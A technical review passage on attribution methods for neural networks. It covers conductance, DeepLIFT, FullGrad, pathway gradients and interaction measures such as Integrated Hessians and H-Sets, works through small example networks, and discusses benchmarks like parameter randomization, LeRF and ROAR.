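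The new formula also made total conductance much faster to compute, though it gives only the column totals. Shrikumar and colleagues used a network that recognises handwritten digits to test how well neuron scores predict the effect of resetting a group of neurons to their baseline activations. In the second convolutional layer, DeepLIFT's error was 43% lower than conductance's, and DeepLIFT took 15 seconds instead of 564. With the rescale rule alone, DeepLIFT's error was about the same as conductance's, so the lower error came from the RevealCancel rule.

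Choosing a separate baseline for each hidden layer can also mean that the scores no longer add up from one layer to the next. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about using integrated gradients between layers, considers each layer's average activation as a baseline. Suppose a feature is 0 or 2 equally often and feeds into a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1). The neuron's average activation is 0.5, but its activation at the average input of 1 is 0, so the two layers' baselines are inconsistent. Conductance avoids this because a single baseline image determines the baseline activations of every layer.

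### FullGrad

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, score neurons as well as pixels because a single pixel rarely matters alone. They write that the neuron scores "account for interactions between the input features".

Their method keeps the bias terms that gradient times input leaves out, so that the scores sum to the output of a ReLU network:

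f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ·∂f/∂bⱼ.

The proof starts with a network without biases. Multiplying its input by a positive number k multiplies every activation, and so the output, by k. If k = 1 + ε for a small positive ε, the output rises by ε·f(x). According to the gradient, the rise is ε·Σ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, so f(x) must equal Σ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the same argument covers networks with biases.

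In the small network, the input terms sum to 4.2 and the bias term of h1 is −2, so the output is 2.2. The input terms count the joint effect of x1 and x2 twice, and the bias term corrects for this at h1, the neuron that combines the two features.

However, a bias term doesn't generally measure the strength of an interaction. If the bias of h1 were −1.5, the four-term interaction test would give 1, but the bias term would be −3.

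### Why a map of input features is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that no attribution map for piecewise linear functions, which include ReLU networks, can have both of two properties that seem reasonable. Within one linear region, such a function has the form f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of slopes and b is a constant.

- **Weak dependence:** within a linear region, the map stays the same for every input and depends only on w and b.
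- **Completeness:** the output can be worked out from the map and the input. This is broader than requiring the scores to sum to the output.

The proof has four steps:

1. With D features, w and b together contain D + 1 numbers.
2. By weak dependence, the map in that region is a function of those D + 1 numbers alone. But the map has only D numbers, one per feature.
3. Two different functions, w·x + b and w′·x + b′, must therefore share a map.
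4. By completeness, the same map and input must always give the same output. The two functions would then agree throughout the region, which is possible only if w = w′ and b = b′. This contradicts step 3.

For example, the functions 2x and 2x + 3 have the same gradient map, a single score of 2. At x = 1 their outputs are 2 and 5, so no rule can recover the output from the map alone.

The third step assumes that the map changes continuously with w and b. Without this assumption, a single score could encode two numbers, for instance by alternating their digits, but nobody could read such a map as a measure of importance. The result also holds for completeness relative to a baseline, except in special cases such as networks without biases.

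Integrated gradients (IG) is complete, so it can't have weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The feature with the larger attribution changes from x2 to x1, although the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at all three points. They call this counterintuitive, but it is a flaw only if the attributions are supposed to describe sensitivity at the input. IG attributes the whole change in output from the baseline, and the output is more sensitive to x2 along the first part of that path.

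The full list of gradients and bias terms has both properties because it isn't limited to one number per feature. Adding just one number to the gradients would have been enough. Around (1, 1, 1), the small network is 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 0.2·x3 − 2, so its slopes and the constant −2 determine the output. Listing the bias terms separately also shows which neurons the constant comes from.

### Collapsing the terms into one image

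A convolutional network has too many bias terms to read as a list. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore draw the terms of each channel as a small image, take absolute values, rescale the result to between 0 and 1, enlarge it and add up all the images. They call the sum FullGrad. Sarpong and Commey describe FullGrad as exactly complete, which is true of the list of terms but not of this image.

Taking absolute values counts corrections as additional evidence. In the small network, the −2 at h1 belongs to x1 and x2 jointly. Sharing it equally between them gives (1, 1, 0.2), the same scores as IG. Ignoring its sign gives (3, 3, 0.2), which makes the double counting worse. Rescaling also removes the difference in size between channels that contribute a lot and channels that contribute almost nothing. The image leaves out the biases of fully connected layers because those neurons have no position.

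Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the image is only an approximation and that the best way to combine the terms depends on the task. Keeping the signs worked better when they erased pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, but taking absolute values worked better when they removed the least relevant pixels from handwritten digits.

The decomposition itself fails in transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its attention layers update each patch with a weighted average over all the patches, and the weights also depend on the image, so the network multiplies activations together. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows that multiplying two activations doubles the total of the input terms. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), the two terms are 1 each and add up to 2, but the output is 1. A common normalisation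 step instead shrinks the total almost to zero.

Mehri and colleagues restore the balance by changing only the backward pass, where they treat attention weights as constants and halve the gradient of each factor in some other products. These changes raised the average score of an extended version of FullGrad from 48.1 to 62.8 in a test that hides the highest-scoring patches first. But because the attention weights are treated as constants, the map leaves out a patch's influence on how much attention other patches receive.

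### Neuron paths in vision transformers

Instead of applying a single threshold, Wang and colleagues choose one neuron from each layer in turn. The joint score that guides the choice is

JAS = Σₙ aₙ · ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(αa₁, …, αa_N)/∂aₗ dα,

where a₁ to a_N are the activations of the neurons on the path and F is the probability of the image's label. All the neurons grow from zero together, so the score can reflect how they work in combination.

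The formula multiplies every activation by every neuron's gradient, so it doesn't satisfy completeness. If F = a₁ + a₂ and the activations are 1 and 3, removing both neurons lowers the output by 4, but the joint score is (1 + 3) × (1 + 1) = 8.

The neurons it selects still measurably affect accuracy. Setting the 12 neurons of each path to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4% in the transformer pretrained on labelled images and by 26.5% in the one pretrained to reconstruct images. Removing the most active neuron in each layer instead changed accuracy by +0.07% and −2.8%. Doubling the path's activations raised accuracy by 2.04% and 7.28%, though this is less surprising, since the method chose neurons that support the image's label.

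Images of the same class often shared neurons on their paths, and similar classes had similar paths. But the method doesn't trace the path back to the image, so it produces no attribution map. It also considers only the neurons between attention layers, and a path can't contain two neurons from the same layer.

### Correcting attention maps with learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. It computes

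f = ReLU(E·x + c), x̂ = D·f + d,

where x is the list of activations, f lists the strengths of the learned features, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training makes x̂ close to x while penalising the total size of f. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, a thesis at TU Wien, uses autoencoders that expand 768 activations into 49,152 learned features. The motivation is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated patterns.

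The thesis uses these features to correct TransMM, an existing method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients and combines the results across layers. For each patch, with g as the gradient of the output with respect to the patch's activations, the correction works as follows:

1. Multiply the strength of each learned feature by the output's slope in that feature's direction, and add up the products: s = Σₖ fₖ·(Dᵀg)ₖ.
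2. Subtract the median score of all the patches and divide by their typical distance from it, which gives ŝ.
3. Multiply the attention paid to the patch by a gate, exp(log(C)·tanh(κŝ)), where κ controls how sharply the gate responds.

If C is 10, the gate ranges from 0.1 to 10, and a patch with the median score keeps its original attention.

Šula tested the maps on three image datasets. SaCo, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures whether patches with higher scores have larger effects when removed. The gates raised it from 0.459 to 0.507 on chest X-rays, from 0.504 to 0.656 on endoscopy images and from 0.250 to 0.337 on ordinary photographs. Two other measures also improved on all three datasets, although one of these six improvements was not statistically significant.

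The gates sometimes reduced attention to the wrong parts of an image. A feature for fur helped to identify some dogs, but in photographs of giant pandas the gate reduced attention to the fur. The same happened with a feature for feathers in photographs of vultures and eagles.

The improvement probably does not depend on the learned features. The sum in step 1 equals g·(D·f), the gradient times the reconstructed activations without the constant d, so the individual features drop out of the score. On the two medical datasets, the autoencoders captured over 90% of the variance in the layers used, so plain activation times gradient might produce nearly the same gates, but Šula did not test this.

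As a control, Šula shuffled the columns of D so that each feature was given another feature's direction. SaCo fell to 0.434, 0.567 and 0.242. Šula concludes that the gates need meaningful features, but shuffling also ruins the reconstruction, which would explain the drop equally well.

The gates also depend on the assumption that a feature's activity in a patch is evidence about that patch. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that the patch where a feature is active often isn't what activates it, because attention mixes information from the whole image. One feature appeared to detect an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose. They used attribution methods to trace such features back to input patches, and these patches were better at restoring or suppressing a feature than the patches where it was most active.

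## What neuron-guided attribution captures of feature interactions

Khakzar and colleagues made two claims for the pathway gradient. One version of their paper, *On Sparse Critical Paths of Neural Response*, says that because neurons guide the attribution, it inherently takes interactions between input features into account. The 2021 conference paper instead refers to correlations between pixels, which a footnote distinguishes from interactions. The claim about interactions is partly right for the choice of neurons, but it doesn't hold for the finished map. A ReLU network combines features non-additively at its neurons, so choosing neurons can keep or discard a combination as a whole. The map then gives each pixel a single number, which can't show which pixels acted together.

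### The argument from objects

Khakzar and colleagues consider an ideal classifier applied to an image of an object. Removing one pixel of the object doesn't affect the classifier's score, whichever other pixels are present, but removing the whole object does. They therefore want one Shapley value for the whole object.

There are too many groups of pixels to test each one, and a large group that contains the important pixels may score as high as a small one. Researchers therefore look for the smallest group with a high score, but the search can find adversarial patterns unless they also require something like smoothness. Khakzar and colleagues use neurons instead, because the network has already learned from its training data which pixels belong together.

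The first step of this argument can't be right as stated. If removing a single pixel never changed the score, whichever others were present, we could delete the whole object one pixel at a time without changing the score, so the object wouldn't matter either. Suppose an object has 100 pixels and the classifier outputs 1 if at least 60 of them are visible and 0 otherwise. Removing one pixel from the complete object leaves the output at 1. But if the pixels are added in random order, the 60th changes the output from 0 to 1, and each pixel has a 1-in-100 chance of being the 60th. Each pixel's Shapley value is therefore 0.01, and the 100 values sum to 1, the value of the whole object.

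The example also describes an interaction, though Khakzar and colleagues present it as being about correlation. In an additive model, removing a group changes the output by the sum of the changes from removing its members one at a time. Here that sum is 0, but removing the whole group changes the output by 1. Correlation can explain why training produced a network that responds to the whole object. After training, though, the pathway gradient depends only on the network and the image, so correlations in the data can affect the map only through their effect on the trained network.

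The same ambiguity affects an experiment that Khakzar and colleagues cite as evidence. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey patches of different sizes and found that the resulting maps focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. Khakzar and colleagues attribute this to ignoring correlations between pixels, while Ancona and colleagues attribute it to the network's nonlinearity. Both may be right, if correlated pixels in the training data led to the nonlinearity, but the experiment only shows the nonlinearity.

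Grouping features changes their total Shapley value only if the group interacts with something outside it. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, so x1 and x2 together have 2/3. If we treat x1 and x2 as a single player, that player and x3 each have a value of 1/2. In the small network, x1 and x2 interact only with each other, so both calculations give 2.

Removing a neuron is also an imperfect substitute for removing a group of pixels, because other neurons can still use those pixels. Suppose the small network had an extra neuron, ReLU(x1), with an output weight of 1. Removing h1 would still lower the output by 2, but removing x1 and x2 would lower it by 3. Neurons, like pixels, can also be redundant, so that removing just one doesn't change the output.

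### What selecting neurons achieves

Scoring neurons can still improve on scoring pixels, for a reason that has little to do with interactions. Consider a network with 101 features, all equal to 1:

ReLU(0.02·(x1 + … + x100)) + 0.2·ReLU(x101).

The first 100 features are the pixels of an object and the last is a stray pixel in the background. The gradient is 0.02 for each object pixel and 0.2 for the stray one, so a gradient map ranks the stray pixel first. The neuron for the object has a score of 2 and the neuron for the stray pixel has a score of 0.2, so a pathway of one neuron keeps the object and drops the stray pixel.

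Selection helps here because the first neuron adds up many small contributions before they are ranked. But the network is additive for all non-negative features, so there are no interactions to capture. If neuron-guided maps do better than pixel-based ones on a benchmark, that alone isn't evidence that they capture interactions.

Selection also helps when features interact. In the small network, x1 and x2 reach the output only through h1, so the pathway gradient includes both or neither. A method that selected features one at a time could keep x1 and drop x2, even though x1 contributes nothing without x2.

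However, a neuron's score doesn't show whether its inputs interact. The functions 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(x1 + x2) both output 2 at (1, 1), and the neuron in each has a score of 2. The four-term interaction test with a zero baseline gives 2 for the first function and 0 for the second.

Some interactions also leave no active neuron to select. *CAFE* (2023), a paper on features that conflict with each other, uses the example of a network that computes XNOR, which is 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. At (1, 1), the two features push the input of both hidden neurons to zero. One network that behaves this way is

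1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1).

The interaction test gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, as strong as in the small network. But both neurons are inactive at (1, 1), so the pathway is empty and the map is blank. Comparing each neuron with its activation on the baseline input, which solved this problem in the OR-like network, doesn't help here because both neurons are also zero at (0, 0). The Shapley values of the features are zero too, since whichever feature is added first lowers the output by 1 and the other raises it back by 1.

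### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

The grouping argument holds only if the pixels a neuron responds to belong together. But Arora, Wu and colleagues note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the concepts a network uses may not correspond to single neurons. If a neuron responds to both ears and wheels, selecting it may add wheels to the explanation for a cat prediction.

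Let x1 stand for an ear and x2 for a wheel, and take the network

y = m − n, where m = ReLU(x1 + x2) and n = ReLU(x2).

For non-negative features, n cancels the wheel's effect on m, so the output is x1. At (1, 1), the plain gradient is (1, 0), which is correct. The NeuronMCT scores are 2 for m and 1 for n, so a pathway of one neuron contains only m. Freezing n removes the cancellation, and the map becomes (1, 1). The wheel now gets the same attribution as the ear, although the wheel has no effect on the output.

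A deeper network offers some protection. If an earlier neuron detected the wheel by itself, its effects through m and n would cancel, so its score would be zero. The method would then freeze that neuron, and the wheel would disappear from the map. Mixed neurons are also less of a problem when the image contains only one of the things they respond to, because the earlier neurons that detect the others are probably dead.

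So mixed neurons weaken the grouping argument more the more common they are, but they don't refute it. Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe the computation in language models as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. This makes it more plausible that a small set of neurons can explain an output, but it doesn't show that each neuron's inputs form a meaningful group, and the finding may not hold for image classifiers.

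### One score per feature

Even if every selected neuron represented a real combination, the final map wouldn't show it. Compare the small network with an additive network:

- f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.2·ReLU(x3)
- q = 2·ReLU(x1) + 2·ReLU(x2) + 0.2·ReLU(x3)

At (1, 1, 1), the neurons of q have scores of 2, 2 and 0.2. If we discard only the lowest-scoring neuron in each network, the attribution maps for f and q are both (2, 2, 0), even though x1 and x2 interact with strength 2 in f and don't interact in q.

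Computing the gradient more carefully would not help, because the two functions have the same shape near this input. If we subtract 2 from q, both functions equal 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 0.2·x3 − 2 around (1, 1, 1). They differ only where x1 + x2 falls below 1 and h1 switches off, so distinguishing them requires information about their behavior that far from the input.

This is a general consequence of the local linearity that Khakzar and colleagues prove. Inside its linear region, a pathway computes a linear function, in which features don't interact. Because of this linearity, which also keeps the pathway's gradient stable, the gradient describes an additive approximation.

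The difference is still visible in the pathway if each selected neuron gets its own map. These maps would be (2, 2, 0) for h1 in the small network, but (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) for the two neurons of q. Conductance already provides such a breakdown. However, a shared neuron doesn't prove that its inputs interact.

Ancona and colleagues make a broader argument using a property they call sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every group of n features, the scores in the group sum to the change in output from removing the whole group:

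Σ_{i ∈ S} aᵢ = F(x) − F(x without S), for every S with n features.

An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every subset of n features, the attributions sum to the change in the output when those features are removed. When n is the total number of features, this property is completeness. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT and removing one feature at a time satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only when the model behaves linearly. They explain intuitively that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture nonlinear interactions.

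The small network shows why no other formula could do better. Removing x1 or x2 alone lowers the output by 2, so each would have to score 2. But removing both also lowers it by 2, so their scores would have to sum to 2 instead of 4. Three features have only three scores, which would have to match the effects of removing seven different groups of features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 scores and almost 50 million pairs of pixels.

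How much feature interactions matter depends on the model. Ancona and colleagues removed random groups of features and measured the correlation between the sum of their scores and the change in output. Scores from removing one feature at a time were the most accurate for very small groups, but became less accurate as the groups grew. In one network that recognised a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that this method ranked highest changed the output more at first, but after about 20 removals, removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients changed it more. Many of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were in the empty middle of the zero, where no single pixel mattered much but several together did. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to perfect for almost all group sizes, because each word contributed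 more or less independently.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested attribution maps on a task with a known interaction. Each image was 8 by 8 pixels, and four of the pixels formed a shape that determined the class. In one version, the class was the exclusive-or (XOR) of the shape's pixel values, so no pixel was informative alone. Katakam scored each map on its overlap with the shape, with a negative score if the background received more attribution than the shape. No map scored above 0.01, and integrated gradients scored −0.142. Katakam concludes that XOR requires second-order methods, which examine how one feature's slope depends on another feature.

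The plain gradient and integrated gradients did somewhat better on another measure. Their highest-scoring pixel lay inside the shape for 21% and 20% of images, respectively, compared with 5% for random maps. An XOR-like function can have steep slopes at the right pixels, with signs that depend on the other pixels, so a gradient can find some of the pixels involved without showing that they work together. Katakam did not test the pathway gradient. Grad-CAM, which also works through neurons, never placed its highest score inside the shape, but its grid was probably too coarse for such small images.

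### Reading interactions from weights

An interaction normally appears in a second derivative, ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, which measures how the slope for x1 changes as x2 changes. For x1·x2, it equals 1. In a ReLU network, the slopes are constant within each linear region, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. It doesn't exist on the boundaries, where the slopes jump. In the small network, the slope for x1 jumps from 0 to 2 where x1 + x2 = 1. The entire interaction is on that boundary, so the second derivative is 0 at (1, 1, 1).

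Tsang and colleagues avoid derivatives by reading interactions from the network's weights. For a set of features S and a neuron i in the first hidden layer, they define the interaction strength

ωᵢ(S) = zᵢ · μ(|wᵢ,S|).

Here wᵢ,S contains the weights from the features in S to the neuron, and μ is a kind of average. This average must be zero if any of the weights is zero, because a feature that doesn't reach the neuron can't interact there. The minimum meets this condition, but the ordinary mean doesn't. The factor zᵢ is an upper limit on how strongly the neuron can affect the output, calculated by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the neuron to the output and adding up the products.

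With the minimum, the strength for x1 and x2 at h1 is 2 × min(1, 1) = 2. In the additive network q, no neuron receives both features, so the strength is 0.

There are about 2ᵖ possible sets of p features, so the method considers only p − 1 of them at each neuron. It sorts the features by the size of their weights and takes the top two, the top three and so on. It then ranks the sets by their total strength across neurons. During training, a penalty on the weights weakens unnecessary connections, since otherwise almost every feature would appear to interact with every other. Tsang and colleagues can also add a separate small network for each feature, so that the main network doesn't create false interactions by representing individual effects.

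Once the network is trained this way, finding interactions takes very little computation. But the ranking describes the network as a whole, not its output on one input. It also ignores biases, so it assigns a strength of 1 to ReLU(x1 + x2), whose inputs don't interact when they are non-negative.

Restricting the search to the first hidden layer saves time, and Tsang and colleagues report that it is enough for good results. However, it makes the measured interaction strength depend on how the network's layers are connected. If x1 and x2 first passed through separate ReLUs and were combined at h1 in a second layer, the network would have the same output for all non-negative features, but the interaction strength would be 0. In an image classifier such as VGG-16, each first-layer neuron receives only a 3-by-3-pixel patch, so the method couldn't detect an interaction between a bird's eye and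 its wing.

### Integrated Hessians and Shapley interaction indices

Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives each feature a score, and the second divides that score among all the features. With a zero baseline, the part of x1's score that goes to x2 is

Γ₁₂ = x1·x2 · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(αβx)/∂x1∂x2 dα dβ.

The method replaces each ReLU with softplus to obtain usable second derivatives. This turns the sudden jump in slope into a gradual rise. A sharper softplus makes the rise steeper but keeps it the same height. The path from the baseline to the input passes through the whole rise, so the result barely depends on the sharpness once the softplus is close to a ReLU.

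In the small network, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ both approach (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, as the softplus becomes sharper, so the pair's total approaches about 0.69. Both terms are 0 in q, so the method distinguishes the two networks. But x1 and x2 have a joint effect of 2, and the other 1.31 goes to terms that pair each feature with itself. Similarly, the output of x1·x2 at (1, 1) comes entirely from an interaction, but only half of it appears as one. The pair scores therefore do not directly measure how much of the output is due to interactions.

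Computing the second derivatives between one feature and all the others takes one additional backward pass. Doing this for every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image, at 50 points along a path, would take 500,000 additional passes.

Shapley interaction indices avoid second derivatives altogether, because they need only the network's outputs. The basic version averages the four-term test over every possible set of other features:

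Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ].

In the small network, the index for x1 and x2 is 2. Like the exact Shapley value, the index takes too many network runs to compute for the pixels of a photograph.

Using patches instead of pixels leaves fewer pairs to test. A photograph divided into 14 by 14 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches. Testing each pair once, with all the other patches present, takes about 19,300 runs of the network. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, describe a method called MoXI that similarly reduces the computation needed for Shapley interactions from exponential to quadratic in the number of patches. They object that patches hide how individual pixels depend on one another.

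| Method | Small network f | Additive network q | XNOR network at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway gradient (map) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Weight-based strength, using the minimum | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated Hessians, Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁ | 0.69 | 0 | No limit |
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Integrated Hessians has no limit for the XNOR network as the softplus gets sharper. The straight path runs exactly along the boundaries of both neurons, so the second derivative keeps growing along the whole path. All three interaction methods still detect the interaction that the feature scores miss.

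### H-Sets

Mehrotra and colleagues designed H-Sets to find larger groups of interacting pixels in image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts.
2. Choose the pixel in a region with the highest integrated gradients score as a starting point.
3. Compute the second derivatives between this pixel and all the others, and add the pixels for which the value exceeds a threshold of 0.5.
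4. Repeat from the newly added pixels until the set has 2,000 members, or 3,000 for photographs of birds.
5. Build five such sets, give each a score and combine them into one map.

A set of interacting features can be grown from pairs because features can interact jointly only if every smaller group of two or more of them also interacts. The reverse isn't true, so a chain of interacting pairs doesn't guarantee that the whole set interacts jointly.

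Mehrotra and colleagues found that softplus produced noisy interactions, so they use another smooth substitute. Their printed formula approximates the slope of a ReLU instead of its output. Away from zero, its derivative, which stands in for the missing second derivative, is

τ / (z² + τ)^(3/2),

where z is the neuron's input and τ controls the smoothing. At (1, 1, 1) in the small network, z is 1 for h1, and its output weight is 2. The second derivative for x1 and x2 is therefore 0.71 if τ is 1, but 0.17 if τ is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, H-Sets would link the two features only in the first case. Integrated Hessians is less sensitive to smoothing in this network because its path crosses the boundary, while H-Sets measures second derivatives only at the image itself.

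The threshold also excludes negative interactions. The smoothed second derivative is negative for the redundant features of the OR-like network, so H-Sets would not link them. Yet Khakzar and colleagues' example of the object is about redundancy, since the remaining pixels can make up for a missing one.

To score a set, H-Sets draws random subsets of it. For each subset, it measures how steeply the output changes as those pixels move together towards their actual values, averages the size of this slope along the path from the baseline, and then sums these averages over the subsets. Mehrotra and colleagues say the total estimates the Harsanyi dividend, but their formula lacks the dividend's minus signs, so it doesn't subtract the effects of smaller subsets. For the additive function x1 + x2 at (1, 1), the slopes for the three non-empty subsets are 1, 1 and √2, so the set gets a positive score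 even though x1 and x2 don't interact. Whether H-Sets captures interactions therefore depends on how it forms the sets, not on how it scores them.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the maps on 1,000 correctly classified images per setting, using four networks on ImageNet and four on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Their main measure, ROAD, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates based on their surroundings and gives a higher score the more accuracy falls. H-Sets had the highest score in all eight settings. It scored 0.26 to 0.38 on ImageNet, compared with 0.06 to 0.30 for integrated gradients, and 0.60 to 0.65 on CUB, compared with 0.56 to 0.61.

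Their other experiments make it doubtful that second derivatives account for the improvement. When H-Sets started from random pixels within the regions, its scores on the birds fell to between 0.49 and 0.57, below integrated gradients for three of the four networks. Raising the second-derivative threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 had no consistent effect on the ImageNet score of the one network for which they report this test. A useful control would start from the same pixels but add their nearest neighbours instead of the pixels with large second derivatives. If its maps scored as well, the benefit would come from the starting points and the compact regions.

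H-Sets took an average of 16 to 46 seconds per image, depending on the network and dataset, while integrated gradients took less than 0.3 seconds. Mehrotra and colleagues have not yet adapted H-Sets to vision transformers. The five sets are worth keeping for studying interactions, because once H-Sets combines them into one map, each pixel again has a single score.

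## How the methods score on standard benchmarks

A pathway gradient map can't show which pixels acted together, but it may still rank pixels better than other maps. Khakzar and colleagues compared it with other methods on three benchmarks. The parameter randomization test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. LeRF removes the lowest-ranked pixels, and ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels and retrains the network.

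### Randomizing the weights

If an attribution map explains a trained network, it should change when random weights replace the trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 parameter randomization test checks this by randomizing one layer after another, starting at the output, and comparing the new map with the original after each step. Khakzar and colleagues ran the test on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. Lower similarity is better, and they measured it with rank correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch.

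The pathway gradient clearly passed. In 2019, Khakzar and colleagues found that PruneGrad, their earlier version of the method, changed about as much as the plain gradient, the most sensitive method they compared. Guided backpropagation failed both times because it largely reproduces the input image regardless of the weights.

Passing the test rules out only one kind of failure. The plain gradient passes it too, but has some of the worst scores on the other two benchmarks. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, left the test out of their comparison of 14 methods because it is a pass-or-fail check and doesn't measure how good a map is.

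*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) goes further and argues that the size of the change is misleading. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules change little under randomization, but they predicted how covering parts of images with blurred patches would affect the output much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did.

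One cause is that SSIM rewards noise. For each pair of matching patches, it includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A method that produced random scores would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which may explain part of their success.

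The other cause is that the later layers are randomized first. The early layers are still trained at that point, and a correct map should still reflect them. Suppose we replace only the output weights of the small network, 2 and 0.2, with −0.7 and 1.3. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) changes from (2, 2, 0.2) to (−0.7, −0.7, 1.3), but x1 and x2 still have equal scores. At (0, 0, 1), where h1 is inactive, x1 and x2 both score zero whatever the output weights are.

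Binder and colleagues found the same effect in VGG-16. When they randomized the layers after the twelfth, LRP maps still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish rather than grass and the surface of a lake. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomizing a layer were strongly correlated. The network's output had hardly changed, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much either.

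Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the network's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. The argument about early layers no longer holds at the last step of the test, when no trained layer is left, so a method whose map still looks the same at that point has a real problem.

*Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward calculations as well as the maps. Its measure is the Hellinger distance between the routes that two networks' backward passes take:

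H = √( 1 − Σ √(p·q) ),

where p and q are the probabilities of the same route in the two networks and the sum runs over all routes. H is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no route in common. In an image transformer, randomizing just the last layer already moved H well away from zero, and it levelled off near the value for a completely random network. But after full randomization, the map from the paper's version of the alpha-beta rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original. The calculation had changed and the map had kept much of its structure, so the map still fails the test.

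### Removing the least relevant pixels

LeRF, short for "least relevant first", starts with the pixels that a map scores lowest. Researchers remove them in steps, run the network on each altered image, and record how far the output has moved. After k pixels, the change is

|Φ(x) − Φ(x with k pixels removed)| / |Φ(x)|.

The final score is the area under the curve of these changes. A small area means the map correctly marked the removed pixels as unimportant, because the remaining ones were enough to preserve the output. Khakzar and colleagues used a small eight-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs in 500 classes. They used the pathway only to make the map and always measured the output of the original network.

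In the small network at (1, 1, 1), the map (2, 2, 0) ranks x3 last. Removing x3 lowers the output from 2.2 to 2, a change of 9%. Removing x1 as well lowers it to 0, a change of 100%. If a map wrongly ranked x1 last, x1 would be removed first, and the output would change by 91%.

They removed the lowest-ranked pixels first because Srinivas and Fleuret found that random scores did about as well as real attribution methods when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. That order is more likely to create images unlike any the network has seen, and the network's output may then change for that reason alone.

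Gevaert and colleagues point out that LeRF tests only the bottom of the ranking. It also uses only the order of the pixels, so the maps (2, 2, 0) and (100, 1, 0) can get the same score. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change in output, a pixel whose removal raises the output counts against the map as much as one whose removal lowers it. An unchanged output also doesn't show that the network reached it in the same way. In Zhang and McMillan's experiments, partly revealed images restored a prediction mostly through different channels.

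The altered images are unusual even when pixels are removed in this order. Gevaert and colleagues reduce this problem by removing at most 15% of the pixels. Removing a pixel also raises the same problem as choosing a baseline, because no replacement value is truly neutral. Random values add noise, and blurring may leave the information in place. Earlier work that they cite found that the replacement method and the order of removal both strongly affected the scores.

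### Removing pixels and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with the unusual images by letting a new network get used to them:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

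Khakzar and colleagues repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, and trained three networks at each level. If the map identified the important pixels, the new network should have little left to learn from, so lower accuracy is better. They report 105 retraining sessions in total, which fits seven methods, but their appendix lists eight, which would require 120. Because ROAR needs so much retraining, they ran it on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap but not on ImageNet.

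Gevaert and colleagues excluded ROAR because it retrains the network, and the retrained network can use parts of the image that the original one ignored. The result then depends on which pixels are informative in the data rather than on which ones the original network used.

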